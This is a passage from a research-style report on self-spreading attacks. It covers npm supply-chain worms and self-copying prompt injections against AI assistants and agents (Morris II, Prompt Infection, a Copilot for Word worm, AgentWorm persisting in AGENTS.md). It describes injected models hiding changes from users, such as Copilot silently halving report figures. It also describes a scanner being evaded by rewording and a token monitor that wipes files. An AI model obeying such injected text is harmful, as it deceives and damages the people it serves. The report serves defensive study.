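Suppose r is 200 installs an hour, T is two hours, p is 1% and c is 10%. Then R = 200 × 2 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 3.6, and the worm spreads. R falls below 1 when T is less than 1 ÷ (200 × 0.01 × 0.9) = 0.56 hours, or about 33 minutes. If T stays at two hours, cooldowns would have to block more than 75% of installs to bring R below 1.

The limit depends heavily on how popular the packages are. With 20,000 installs an hour instead of 200, T would have to be less than 20 seconds. No one can notice and remove a release that quickly, so a worm that starts in a very popular package will probably reach some other publishers. Defenders have a better chance of stopping the worm from spreading further from those publishers, because most of them have less popular packages. ChainDrop seems to fit this pattern, since many of its victims probably caught the worm directly from Jared Wray's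 packages.

The formula simplifies T, which lasts until defenders have both removed the infected release and revoked the stolen token. It also treats c as independent of T, although a one-day cooldown gives no protection against a release that stays up for two days.

There seems to be no good measurement of p. ChainDrop apparently got no lasting credentials from the ten Backstage builds that ran it, but ten builds from one project are too few to estimate p.

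### Noticing and removing malicious releases

An outside researcher working for StepSecurity detected TanStack's infected releases within 20 minutes (Linsley, 2026, *Postmortem*), compared with 33 minutes in the example. The files still stayed available for hours.

Other attacks had the same problem. The table counts times from the first malicious release of the package or project named.

| Attack | First warning | Removal |
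|---|---|---|
| `eslint-scope`, July 2018 | 37 minutes after | About two hours after |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Within 20 minutes | Hours after |
| AsyncAPI, July 2026 | About an hour before | Just over four hours after |
| `keyv`, August 2026 | 27 minutes before | About 100 minutes after |

In all four cases, most of the exposure came after someone had noticed a problem. At AsyncAPI and `keyv`, the warning came before the malicious release existed. Faster detection alone would therefore have saved less time than faster action by people who could remove releases or block the compromised account.

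Removal can also be uneven. Snyk's *Inside the keyv npm Compromise* (2026) reports that eight of Wray's eleven infected releases were still the versions npm would install by default at 11:16 UTC, 37 minutes after npm had started removing infected releases.

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructed 12 attacks on npm and PyPI in which the attacker published with a maintainer's stolen credentials. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours and, where the removal time is known, for at most two and a half days. With the assumed values above, a 3.1-hour window gives an R of about 5.6. Real outbreaks ended anyway, which suggests that r or p is usually much lower than in the example, at least after the first hop.

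GitHub has also tried to delay the first malicious release. Since June 2026, it has made high-impact npm accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the account's email address or uses a two-factor recovery code. This might have delayed the March 2026 attack on `axios`, a popular library for making web requests, because Santos-Grueiro found that the attacker had changed the email address on the maintainer's account before publishing. An attacker who neither changes the address nor uses a recovery code would not trigger the delay.

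### Scanning before release

npm now scans new versions before anyone can install them. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), which announced the change on 28 July, says the scan typically takes about five minutes but can take 15 or more. npm then publishes the version, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

Scanning that stops a share s of infected releases multiplies R by 1 − s. If a worm copies itself unchanged, s is close to 0 or 1, because a scanner that recognises one copy should recognise the rest. Once a scanner recognises the worm, the attacker would have to change the code and start again.

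While the scan is pending, a maintainer who spots a malicious release cannot withdraw or deprecate it. The maintainer can still change which version npm installs by default, but that does not protect projects whose version ranges accept the malicious one.

OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* doubts that scanning packages before publication will stop serious attacks. It notes that by April 2026 npm was already scanning every version after publication. GitHub said at the time that a person confirmed each detection, because even a 1% false alarm rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day. OpenSourceMalware argues that nobody could review that many cases in five minutes, so npm must now be blocking releases automatically.

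That does not quite follow, because npm can hold doubtful releases for longer, but the concern about false alarms is reasonable. GitHub also said that hundreds of new packages a day contained malicious code, so a scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate could raise about as many false alarms as correct ones.

Guo and colleagues tested 11 malware detection tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless package versions. The best tool had an F1 score of about 96%, a measure that combines the share of malware a tool finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. In about 80% of the malware, the attackers had not tried to hide their code, which the researchers attribute to the lack of compulsory scanning before release. Attackers now have a reason to hide their code, so the same tools may do worse on future malware.

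ChainDrop began a week after GitHub announced the scan and infected more than 400 packages. This is weak evidence that the scan is ineffective, because GitHub gave no start date and the scan may not have been fully working yet.

The evidence from September is stronger. Woollacott reports that the four releases found that month had passed the scan even though they contained exactly the same malicious file as the @antv wave in May. Security companies had published that file's hash, a fingerprint of its contents, months earlier. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido said the releases had slipped through a triage queue, so npm may have mishandled the alert rather than failed to detect the file.

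### How many attacks a cooldown avoids

A cooldown delays the installation of new releases, which gives other people time to find malicious ones before a project installs them. npm's `min-release-age` setting is in days, while pnpm and Yarn use minutes, according to mcollina's *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*. A developer who copied pnpm's default of 1,440 (one day) into npm's settings would set a delay of almost four years.

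Nesbitt (2026), in *package managers need to cool down*, reports that the security engineer William Woodruff examined ten past attacks and found that eight had lasted less than a week. Santos-Grueiro's larger sample gives more detail:

| Cooldown | Malicious releases kept out, of 41 | Malicious npm versions with a public advisory by then, of 4,229 |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 36 | 76% |
| Seven days | 40 | 83% |

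A seven-day cooldown might have let in one release, whose removal time is unknown. The last column comes from a separate count of npm malware, which uses the date of the security advisory to estimate when each version was removed. Advisories often appear after removal, so the true shares are probably higher. But neither count includes undiscovered attacks. The first day of waiting provides much more benefit than the next six combined.

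These results assume a strict cooldown, which blocks every version younger than the set delay. pnpm's default one-day cooldown is looser and allows a version less than a day old if no older version fits the requested range. Santos-Grueiro found that since pnpm 11.1.3, setting the cooldown explicitly makes it strict, even if the developer sets it to one day.

Schneider argues in *Dependency cooldowns* that a cooldown would probably have prevented infections in two major attacks of March 2026, on `axios` and on the Python package LiteLLM. In the Trivy attack that month, however, the attackers overwrote existing versions instead of only publishing new ones. A check of when a version first appeared can miss such a change.

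pnpm also offers an optional check that does not depend on time. It refuses a release with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier one, such as a version without provenance from a project that normally includes it. The rule would have flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, and Santos-Grueiro calculates that the attackers could have got 15 of those through by adding evidence. It also blocked `semver` 6.3.1, a genuine security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. The one-day cooldown would have kept out more attacks without needing earlier provenance.

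Few projects used cooldowns before July 2026, when GitHub gave Dependabot, its tool for proposing dependency updates, a default cooldown of three days. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that use Dependabot. Between July 2025 and April 2026, 135 of them, or about 9%, adopted Dependabot's cooldown, most commonly with a delay of seven days.

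That 9% does not measure c. Popular repositories may be more careful than other projects, and although Dependabot's cooldown delays proposed updates, an ordinary install can still choose the newest version in a range. Renovate's *minimum release age* describes how Renovate, a similar tool, closes part of this gap by making npm ignore versions that are too new, including those of indirect dependencies, when it updates a lock file.

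### Whether someone has to install first

A common objection to cooldowns is that they only work because other people install new versions immediately. If everyone waited a week, a malicious release might go unnoticed for a week.

People other than the victims also discover attacks. Security companies download and examine new releases without using them in a product, as StepSecurity's researcher did with TanStack. Maintainers can also notice an attack on their own project, as AsyncAPI's did. A participant in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, an online discussion of Woodruff's proposal, points out that maintainers can do this without anyone else downloading the package.

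If everyone delays updates equally, malware that shows itself only in use will also be discovered later. For example, a user of a test version of Debian found the backdoor in `xz`, a compression tool, after noticing that remote logins had become slower. That discovery would presumably have come later if everyone had waited equally long to install that version.

An attacker could also write code that stays inactive until the cooldown ends. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* warns that a waiting period does little against malware that outlasts it. But waiting slows a worm's spread and gives scanners more time to examine its code. If each copy stays inactive for a week, the generation interval grows from minutes or hours to at least a week.

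Sonatype also complains that cooldowns delay urgent fixes along with attacks. Dependabot avoids this by proposing security updates immediately. A participant in the discussion objects that such an exemption encourages attackers to try to use it. Its safety therefore depends on how reliably the process identifies which releases are security fixes.

### When revoking a token deletes files

The usual response to an infection is to revoke every credential the worm could have reached, as quickly as possible. Some worms are now designed to cause further damage when victims do this.

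*Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) describes ChainDrop's token monitor, the program that runs the attacker's command once a stolen GitHub token stops working. The monitor checks the token every 60 seconds and removes itself after running the command, or after 24 hours if the token still works. Marinho could not say what the command would do, because the attacker could change it remotely.

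VentureBeat reports that Wiz found a version of the monitor in May's Mini Shai-Hulud that wiped the home directory if the victim revoked tokens before isolating the machine. Shai-Hulud 2.0 instead started its wipe when it could find no useful credentials.

The monitor appeared again in version 0.5.144 of the `tensorlake` package, which Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) identified as infected on 8 October. Cross (2026), in *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm*, reports that the release was available for only a few hours and that its monitor would delete the home directory on Linux, or the user's folder on Windows, if the victim revoked the stolen GitHub token. Cross wrongly dates the first Shai-Hulud worm to August 2026, so these details should be treated with some caution, but the deletion matches Wiz's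 finding from May.

The infected `tensorlake` release also used the file names `setup.mjs` and `Math_Symbol.js`, which ChainDrop had used two months earlier. npm's scan evidently did not block the release.

Because of the monitor, Marinho recommends a different order of response:

1. Disconnect the machine from the network, but leave it switched on. Without a connection, the monitor cannot receive GitHub's rejection, and the worm cannot send out more data.
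2. Copy the evidence, including the monitor's files, before they disappear.
3. Remove the monitor, the worm and any settings files that could start it again.
4. Revoke the credentials, starting with the npm token because it can spread the worm.
5. Check for packages, repositories and cloud activity that the attacker created with those credentials.

Marinho advises rebuilding CI machines, and any other machine on which the worm definitely ran, instead of trying to clean them.

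This order protects files but can help the worm spread. Disconnecting Maya's laptop stops the copy of the worm on that laptop, but the attacker may already have a copy of her npm token elsewhere. If cleaning up takes two hours, T can grow by two hours. The monitor Marinho describes checks only the GitHub token, so revoking the npm token earlier should not trigger it. Marinho still puts all revocation after the clean-up, which is more cautious because the attacker could send the machine new code.

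If the same token was on several infected machines, Maya has to disconnect all of them before revoking it. GitHub could also trigger the monitors on many machines at once if it revoked stolen tokens in bulk. A victim cannot tell in advance which machines have the monitor, so the problem remains even though Unit 42 doubts whether ChainDrop normally started it.

### Grafana Labs after the removal

Infected code ran on Grafana Labs' CI machines at 19:21 UTC on 11 May 2026, about a minute after TanStack's first malicious release. Even detection within 20 minutes was too late to prevent the theft.

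Grafana Labs replaced the credentials it believed the worm had stolen, but missed one. Sixty hours after the infection, at 07:21 on 14 May, an intruder used the company's delivery bot to make a malicious change. At 13:28 the intruder began copying the company's repositories, and eventually took all of them. A ransom demand followed on the evening of 15 May.

Grafana Labs learned of the demand the next morning and confirmed the break-in that afternoon. At 23:23 on 17 May, more than six days after the infection, it finished revoking or replacing the credentials the intruder might have reached. It refused to pay. The stolen repositories included private code and some business contacts' names and email addresses, but the investigation found no changes to the code the company delivers to users.

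Finding every stolen credential is hard because the evidence is spread across many systems. *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Tan, Brierley and colleagues, 2026) recreated seven attacks in a test environment and compared the logs with what had happened. The best single log source revealed fewer than 40% of the expected attack steps. Combining two complementary sources revealed about 1.6 times as many.

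The intruder at Grafana Labs stole code but did not infect another publisher, so the company's losses do not affect R. An outbreak can therefore be over by that measure while the damage is still growing. Grafana Labs stopped all non-critical code changes and releases on 18 May. Its engineers checked 1,200 repositories for tampering and audited 280 GitHub applications. From 26 May, work on a repository could resume only after a full review and a move to short-lived credentials with narrow permissions.

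## Prompts that copy themselves between applications

In tests, researchers have built self-copying prompts for email assistants, groups of cooperating agents and Copilot for Word, the AI assistant in Microsoft Word.

### The parts of a self-copying prompt

Suppose the self-copying version of the pancake-recipe instruction arrives in an email to Maya. It needs four things to spread:

- **Text that the model obeys.** Maya's assistant should treat the email as something to read, so the prompt has to make the model treat it as a request from Maya.
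- **A copying instruction.** Without it, the recipe would appear in one email and go no further.
- **A task.** Here it is the recipe, but an attacker might choose to leak private information.
- **A channel.** The output has to reach another model, for example through an email, a shared document or a message to another agent.

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, write the first three parts as j, r and m. If G is the model and p is the result of the task, a prompt copies itself when

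G(j + r + m) → j + r + m + p,

with any amount of ordinary text before and after. The output contains everything the next model needs, so it can serve as the next input. They consider j the only difficult part to write, and point out that people share such text freely online. Many different wordings can fill each role, so blocking one wording does not block the attack.

The formula does not include the channel because the channel is part of the application, so the attacker has to find an application that already sends one model's output to another model.

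### Morris II

Cohen and colleagues named their worm Morris II, after a worm that spread across the internet in 1988. They first posted the work in March 2024 and later revised it. The worm targets email assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means that the assistant searches stored documents for relevant ones and gives them to the model along with the user's request. An infection goes through these steps:

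1. The attacker sends Maya an email containing the prompt. Her assistant stores it in a searchable database of her mail.
2. Maya later asks for a reply to a message from Omar. The assistant looks for the stored emails most similar to Omar's message, and the attacker's email is among them.
3. The model follows the injected instructions. Its draft contains a normal reply, a copy of the prompt and private details from Maya's other emails.
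4. Maya sends the draft. Omar's assistant stores it and can now infect others in the same way.

The attacker does nothing after sending the first email and receives no data, because the prompt can change an email's contents but not its recipient. Maya's private details go to Omar instead. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the aim would be to embarrass people, or to spread propaganda or links to malicious websites.

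Their title calls the worm "zero-click" because Maya does not have to open the attacker's email, though she does have to send a draft with a strange extra section at the end. An attacker could hide the prompt with invisible characters, but the private details would still be visible.

The researchers tested the worm on an email application they built, using real messages from Enron, an energy company whose staff emails became public. They picked 20 employees at random and took 50 sent and 50 received emails from each, 2,000 in all. They added the worm to each mailbox and had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, write 3,000 emails: 1,000 from a subject line, 1,000 by expanding a short draft and 1,000 as replies.

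An attempt counted as a success only if the assistant retrieved the worm, the model copied it exactly, and the model revealed at least one private detail. When the assistant gave the model 20 stored emails, about 20% of the replies and expanded drafts met this standard. The claim that Morris II compromises a new assistant once in every five emails comes from this result. The success rate was lower for emails written from a subject line, because the subjects rarely resembled the worm's text.

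### How retrieval and context size limit the spread

The one-in-five rate depends heavily on mailbox size. Each mailbox held 101 emails, including the worm, and the search excluded the email the assistant was working on. The 20 emails it retrieved were therefore a fifth of the remaining 100, and a random selection would have included the worm 20% of the time. In a mailbox of 10,000 emails, 20 would be 0.2%, so the worm would spread at a similar rate only if its text closely matched what people were writing about.

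An attacker can make the worm's email more likely to be retrieved by changing how it opens. Cohen and colleagues tested five openings. When the assistant retrieved 70% of the mailbox, an opening copied from Wikipedia's article on Enron got the worm retrieved 77.1% of the time. A general message of thanks got it retrieved 19.5% of the time, far below the 70% expected by chance. The rate also depended on the search method. With the Wikipedia opening and 60% of the mailbox retrieved, it ranged from 19.9% to 57.1% across five methods of comparing texts.

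A later paper, *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), studies how an attacker can get injected text retrieved in realistic conditions. One of its test tasks is an email worm much like Morris II. Large mailboxes may therefore give less protection against a careful attacker than the Enron figures suggest.

A larger context (more stored emails per request) is more likely to include the worm, but it also made the stolen data less accurate. In a version of the worm that collected only email addresses, 26% of the addresses in the output were wrong when the model received 10 emails, and 37% were wrong when it received 100. Gemini often invented an address from a person's name.

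The reproduction number for such a worm is roughly

R = n × a × u,

where n is the number of emails an infected assistant writes before someone cleans the mailbox, a is the chance that an email carries a working copy, and u is the chance that the recipient has a vulnerable assistant that is not yet infected. If n is 50, a is 20% and u is 10%, R is exactly 1. If a bigger mailbox cuts a to 2%, R falls to 0.1 and the outbreak ends quickly.

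*Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), the conference version of the work, renames the worm RAGworm and reports that each infected assistant compromised 20 new ones within one to three days. If one email in five carried the worm, infecting 20 assistants would take about 100 emails, each to a different person with a vulnerable assistant. Few people write that many in three days, so the result probably applies better to a busy office where everyone uses the same assistant than to email in general.

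The researchers also tested how well the prompt survived repeated copying by passing it through chains of 20 employees and making sure that each employee's assistant retrieved it. More than 90% of the copies still worked up to the eleventh hop, an average survival rate of about 99% per hop. Copying became less reliable further down the chain, since 82% would have survived all 20 hops at that rate, but only 40% to 80% did, depending on the size of the context.

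Nearly all copies survived 20 hops with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both models are long out of date, so these numbers are weak evidence about current assistants.

### Detecting the copies

Morris II has to reproduce its own text, so defenders can look for the copies. Cohen and colleagues built a detector called the Virtual Donkey, which compares each email the model writes with the emails it received as input. The detector measures the overlap in wording in three ways and warns the user if the overlap is suspiciously high. It does not need a second language model, so it runs quickly and takes little compute.

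The researchers trained and tested the detector on 10,000 generated emails, half of them infected. At its normal setting, it caught every worm in the test but also flagged 2.8% of harmless emails. The least strict setting that still caught every worm reduced this to 1.5%.

Even at that rate, if one generated email in 10,000 contained a worm, the detector would raise about 150 false alarms for each real one, and users might learn to ignore it.

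The researchers also tested the detector on material unlike its training data. One measure of its performance is the AUC, the chance that it scores a random infected email higher than a random harmless one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The AUC stayed at 0.99 or above when the researchers changed the worm's task, and at 0.96 or above when they changed the text that makes the model obey. On a different collection of emails, from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State, it ranged from 0.79 to 0.97 depending on which measures of overlap the detector used. The detector would therefore probably make more mistakes in a new workplace than the headline figures suggest.

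Cohen and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who knows how it works. Such an attacker could try a prompt that makes the model reword the instructions instead of copying them. The overlap would shrink, but a reworded prompt is also more likely to stop working. *AgentWorm* (2026), which describes a worm that rewrites agents' files, found that having a model reword the worm's text made exact matching harder but limited how far the worm could spread.

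### Prompt Infection

Some applications divide a job among several agents that pass messages directly to each other, so the prompt does not have to wait in a mailbox until a search finds it. Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested this in *Prompt Infection* with a chain of agents. One agent read an email, PDF or web page containing the prompt, and others, such as a summariser, an editor and a writer, each worked on the previous agent's output.

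Their prompt had the same parts as Morris II plus a section where agents could share data. In the theft test, an agent with access to a database added personal records to this section, and the prompt carried them to an agent that could write code to send them out. No single agent could both read the database and send out the records. In the other tests, the last agent showed the user a scam or a malicious link and left out the copying instruction so that the user would not see the prompt.

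To find out whether copying mattered, Lee and Tiwari compared the prompt with one that passed on a command without reproducing itself. They used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and two ways of sharing messages:

| What each agent could read | Effect of copying |
|---|---|
| All earlier messages | For scams, malicious links and false content, success was about 14% higher with GPT-4o and about three times as high with GPT-3.5 Turbo. For data theft with more than three agents, copying lowered success by about 8%. |
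| Only part of the earlier conversation | The copying prompt succeeded about 20% less often than it did with full sharing, but the other prompt rarely got past two agents. |

If every agent can read the original document's text in the message history, the prompt does not need to be copied, and requiring a copy only adds a way for the attack to fail. If agents see less of the history, the attack ends when a single agent does not copy the prompt. Limiting what agents share therefore reduces the risk but does not remove it.

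Lee and Tiwari also found that the attack succeeded more often against GPT-4o than against the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. When an attack failed, GPT-4o had usually ignored the prompt, while GPT-3.5 Turbo had more often tried to follow it and made a mistake. A more capable model can be better both at refusing an injection and at carrying it out, so its overall risk depends on which ability improves faster.

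In another experiment, 10 to 50 agents talked in random pairs in a simulated town. One agent started with the prompt among its basic instructions. Infections could at most double each turn, so a town of 10 needed at least four turns to become fully infected, and took 4.7 on average. A town of 50 needed at least six and took about 11, because infected agents increasingly met others that were already infected.

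The prompt's spread again depended on retrieval. Each agent recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a model rated them. GPT-4o gave the prompt an average importance of 1.94 out of 10, and the outbreak died out after three turns. When the researchers added a request for a high rating to the prompt, GPT-4o gave it 10 every time and the whole town became infected. Morris II had to resemble the user's email to be retrieved, but this prompt could influence its ranking directly because a language model rated it.

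Lee and Tiwari's defence, LLM Tagging, labels each message with the name of the agent that wrote it, so the next agent can tell it from a user's request. On its own it reduced successful attacks by only 5%. Marking agents' text with a special symbol stopped every attack at first, but 76% got through once the researchers disguised the words of their prompt. The two defences together stopped all attacks. However, Lee and Tiwari wrote their attacks by hand and warn that automatically generated prompts may be more effective.

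### Tests on newer models and products

No one appears to have published a repeat of either experiment, with the same measurements, on the leading models of 2026. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) ran the Morris II attack on Falcon3, an open model from December 2024, and found that it still worked. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) used injected instructions to extract email subjects from Google's Gemini assistant in Gmail. It describes how an attacker could build a worm from this, but the researchers did not build one.

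The best recent evidence comes from a real product, Copilot for Word. In En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy described a prompt for it that copies itself. The prompt is in small white text on a white page, so people cannot see it. According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, Copilot removes the formatting before it reads a document, so the model receives the full text.

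Suppose Maya asks Copilot to draft a quarterly report from a document that contains the prompt. In Måløy's demonstration, Copilot halved the financial figures in the new report and added a hidden copy of the prompt. According to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*, the prompt presented the copying as a way to keep track of sources, and Copilot did not tell the user about either change. If Omar then uses Maya's report as a source for his own, Copilot can make the same changes again, even if the original document has been deleted. Copilot can also find an infected document by itself when it searches a user's online files.

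Måløy reported the problem to Microsoft on 6 March 2026. A new version of Copilot in April stopped the original prompt, but a reworded one worked. On 14 July Microsoft moved Copilot for Word to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By the next day Måløy had a working prompt again, using GPT-5.6, the newest model at the time. He published the method on 28 July but kept the prompt's exact wording secret.

This shows that the attack was still possible on models two years newer than those in the first experiments. The iTnews account does not report how often the prompt failed, so it does not show how likely the attack is to spread. Gridinsoft's *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* (2026) adds that there was no public evidence of attacks on real organisations, and that opening or sharing an infected file did not trigger the prompt unless someone used the file as a source for Copilot.

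Newer defences try to limit what an injected instruction can do rather than detect it. McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu (2025), in *Prompt Injection 2.0*, describe CaMeL, which keeps text from untrusted sources from changing which actions a program takes. It completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. But Morris II changes the wording of an email the user asked for, not the assistant's actions, so this kind of protection may not stop it.

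*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 kinds of injection on a system of six agents that pass messages to each other. Four changes to the system's design reduced the injections' success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. If each message from an infected agent had a 4.2% chance of infecting a new agent, 24 messages per infected agent would still bring R to about 1.

A prompt may also move between different kinds of application. Suppose each infected email assistant infects an average of 0.5 other email assistants and 0.6 document assistants, and each infected document assistant infects an average of 0.5 other document assistants and 0.6 email assistants. An outbreak confined to either kind would die out, but one that spreads between them can grow because each infection causes 1.1 more on average. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives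 a similar example with a combined figure of 1.092, which falls to 0.381 when defenders isolate the agents and limit what they can store. The numbers in both examples are assumptions, but they illustrate how testing one product at a time can miss a risk.

### Comparison with package worms

Each part of a self-copying prompt has a rough counterpart in a worm such as Shai-Hulud.

| Part | Package worm | Self-copying prompt |
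|---|---|---|
| What starts it | An install, build or import runs the code | A model reads the text and obeys it |
| How it reaches the next victim's machine or model | A version range accepts the infected release | A search or another agent supplies the infected text |
| How it makes a copy | The code adds its own file to another package | The model writes the text again |
| What lets it send the copy | A stolen publish token or a project's release workflow | The application's normal right to send or save text |
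| Who can remove copies | The registry | Whoever controls each mailbox, file or agent |

The comparison is weakest in the first row. Once it runs, Shai-Hulud's code does the same thing on Omar's computer as on Maya's, unless something such as a missing token stops it. A self-copying prompt has to get a model to follow it at every hop. The same model may follow the prompt in one email and not in the next, and an update to the model can make the prompt fail everywhere at once. An update stopped the Word prompt in April, but rewording the prompt got around it.

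A package worm also gains new powers as it spreads, because each stolen token lets it publish packages that it could not publish before. Morris II never gains the right to send an email by itself or choose who receives one. It depends on people who send the drafts. Prompt Infection needs less help because the agents pass on messages automatically, but it can still use only the tools its designers gave them. (Some newer worms avoid these limits by carrying a language model of their own to plan attacks on other computers, as in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026).)

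A self-copying prompt could be harder to clean up than a package worm. npm can remove an infected release for everyone, but no registry holds all the emails and documents that might contain a copy of the prompt. A copy in Omar's mailbox does nothing until a search retrieves it, which could be months after everyone else has deleted theirs.

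## Instructions that persist in agents' files and memory

Morris II took effect only when a search found it in a mailbox. Many newer agents keep files that they read at the start of every session, such as standing instructions or notes about the user. If an injected instruction gets into one of these files, the agent reads it in every session, whatever the user has asked for.

A self-copying prompt has many more chances to spread if it persists in an agent's files. Suppose Maya's agent sends two messages a day to other people's agents, and each message that carries the prompt has a 5% chance of infecting a new agent. If the prompt disappears at the end of the day, R is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 and the outbreak ends almost at once. If it stays in a file for 20 working days, the agent sends 40 messages carrying it and R is 2.

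These files work only if a language model follows the text, unlike the settings files that start ordinary code. So far the evidence comes from test environments. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) cites a September 2026 OpenAI report that self-copying injections emerged while the company was training its models against attacks. The injections copied themselves into emails, files and Slack messages, but OpenAI saw no effect outside simulated tools.

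### AgentWorm

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to messaging apps. It can run commands, browse the web and edit files. At the start of each session, it loads several text files without checking who wrote them. One of these files, `AGENTS.md`, contains its working rules.

The worm in *AgentWorm* uses this file to survive and spread:

1. An infected agent in a shared chat persuades another agent to add the worm's instructions to its `AGENTS.md`.
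2. The next session loads the file, and the agent carries out the attacker's task, such as collecting information about the computer.
3. A further instruction in the file makes the agent include the worm in its replies, where other agents can read it.

The researchers tested the worm on unmodified OpenClaw agents in an isolated network. They delivered it through a web page, through text in the chat, or through a skill package, which is an add-on that teaches an agent a new task. They ran every combination of these three routes, three attacker tasks and five models 50 times, for 2,250 trials. A trial succeeded only if the agent saved the worm, carried out the task in a new session and then passed the worm on.

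| Model | Web page | Skill package | Text in chat | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

Skill packages worked well even against models that usually resisted the other two routes. But the researchers pre-installed the packages as part of the test setup, so the 82% figure may not account for agents declining to install one.

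Repeated attempts also made the attack more likely to succeed. The infected agent could make up to three attempts on each target, with up to eight exchanges in each. Attacks on DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded 54% of the time on the first attempt and 78% of the time within three attempts.

Once the worm was in `AGENTS.md`, no agent removed it. In a separate test, the text was still there after five restarts in all 90 infections. Agents carried out the attacker's task in 78% to 90% of the new sessions, depending on the route.

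The researchers also followed 90 chains of infection for up to five hops. The average chain reached 4.8 hops with skill packages, 4.1 with web pages and 3.0 with text in the chat. These tests apparently used MiniMax-M2.5, the paper's default model and the one that complied most often, so other models would probably produce shorter chains.

An adapted version of the worm also worked on Hermes Agent, a program developed separately from OpenClaw, succeeding in 57% of trials. Hermes scans new skills for dangerous commands and blocked the original version every time, but the researchers reworded the commands until the scanner accepted them.

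### Blocking commands and blocking saved changes

In the tests, limiting the commands that an agent could run stopped the attacker's tasks completely but hardly affected the worm's spread. Agents still saved the worm in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%, because OpenClaw edits files through a different tool from the one that runs commands. An owner who saw no harmful commands could wrongly conclude that the agent was uninfected.

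Sandboxing stopped the worm in every trial. It confines the agent's tools to a temporary container, so a change to `AGENTS.md` disappears when the session ends. The protection does not depend on the model recognising an attack. However, the agent probably also loses useful changes to its own rules unless a person copies them out.

Written warnings were less effective. The researchers added security rules from OpenClaw users to the agents' files. The strictest set, which told agents never to change their own files because of a message, web page or skill, reduced the worm's success rate from 65% to 37% on the four models tested. Once the worm was in the same file as the warning, models often treated the two as equally authoritative and followed the worm's more specific steps.

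None of 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on GitHub had sandboxing turned on. Most were templates or backups, so they are weak evidence of how the more than 40,000 copies of OpenClaw in use are configured.

### The projected reproduction number

*AgentWorm* estimates how fast the worm could spread by assuming that an infected agent meets five other agents in each cycle of interaction and multiplying that number by the success rate. This gives 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 new infections per cycle for Kimi-K2.5 and 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 for MiniMax-M2.5.

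The trials measured the success rates, but nobody measured the five contacts. With fewer contacts, the same success rates give much lower results:

| Agents met per cycle | Kimi-K2.5 | All models | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.26 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 3.15 | 4.20 |

The paper labels these numbers R, but they cover only one cycle, not the whole infection. The paper's main projection assumes that owners clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, so an infection lasts about 20 cycles. At the average success rate, an agent that met one new agent per cycle would then cause about 12 infections, compared with the 0.63 shown in the table. If owners instead cleaned half of all infected agents every cycle, the outbreak would die out in the paper's model at one contact per cycle.

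The assumption of five contacts therefore mainly affects how fast the worm is projected to spread. Whether it spreads at all depends on how many different vulnerable agents each infected agent meets before its owner notices. At a 63% success rate, two are enough to bring R above 1. But the projection treats the whole population as evenly mixed, so it doesn't account for an agent that talks to the same five others every day and soon runs out of agents to infect.

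The success rate can understate the worm's spread because it counts only agents that carried out the attacker's task, and an agent can pass the worm on without doing so. Kimi-K2.5 passed it on in 55% of trials, which would raise its projected figure from 2.0 to 2.75. However, the researchers expect the worm to spread more slowly in real chats, which contain other messages and people who might notice a strange request.

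### Spread measured in simulated communities

*Share-Borne AI Virus* tested a worm that spreads when people share files. Each simulated person had an OpenClaw assistant with a private memory, and the assistants could not message each other. Suppose Maya's assistant reads an infected report and saves the worm's instruction to its memory file. A week later, she asks it to write a handover note, and it adds the instruction to the note. Omar's assistant becomes infected when he asks it to read the note.

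The largest simulations had 30 people, about 190 tasks and three infected files at the start. The researchers ran each of four models in three such communities. Because they had a record of every file that each assistant read, they could estimate who had infected whom, which nobody could do for ChainDrop. This let them calculate R separately for assistants infected early and late:

| Model | R for infections in steps 0–15 | R for infections in steps 16–30 | Assistants reached |
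|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 0.94 | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 0.41 | 77–97% |
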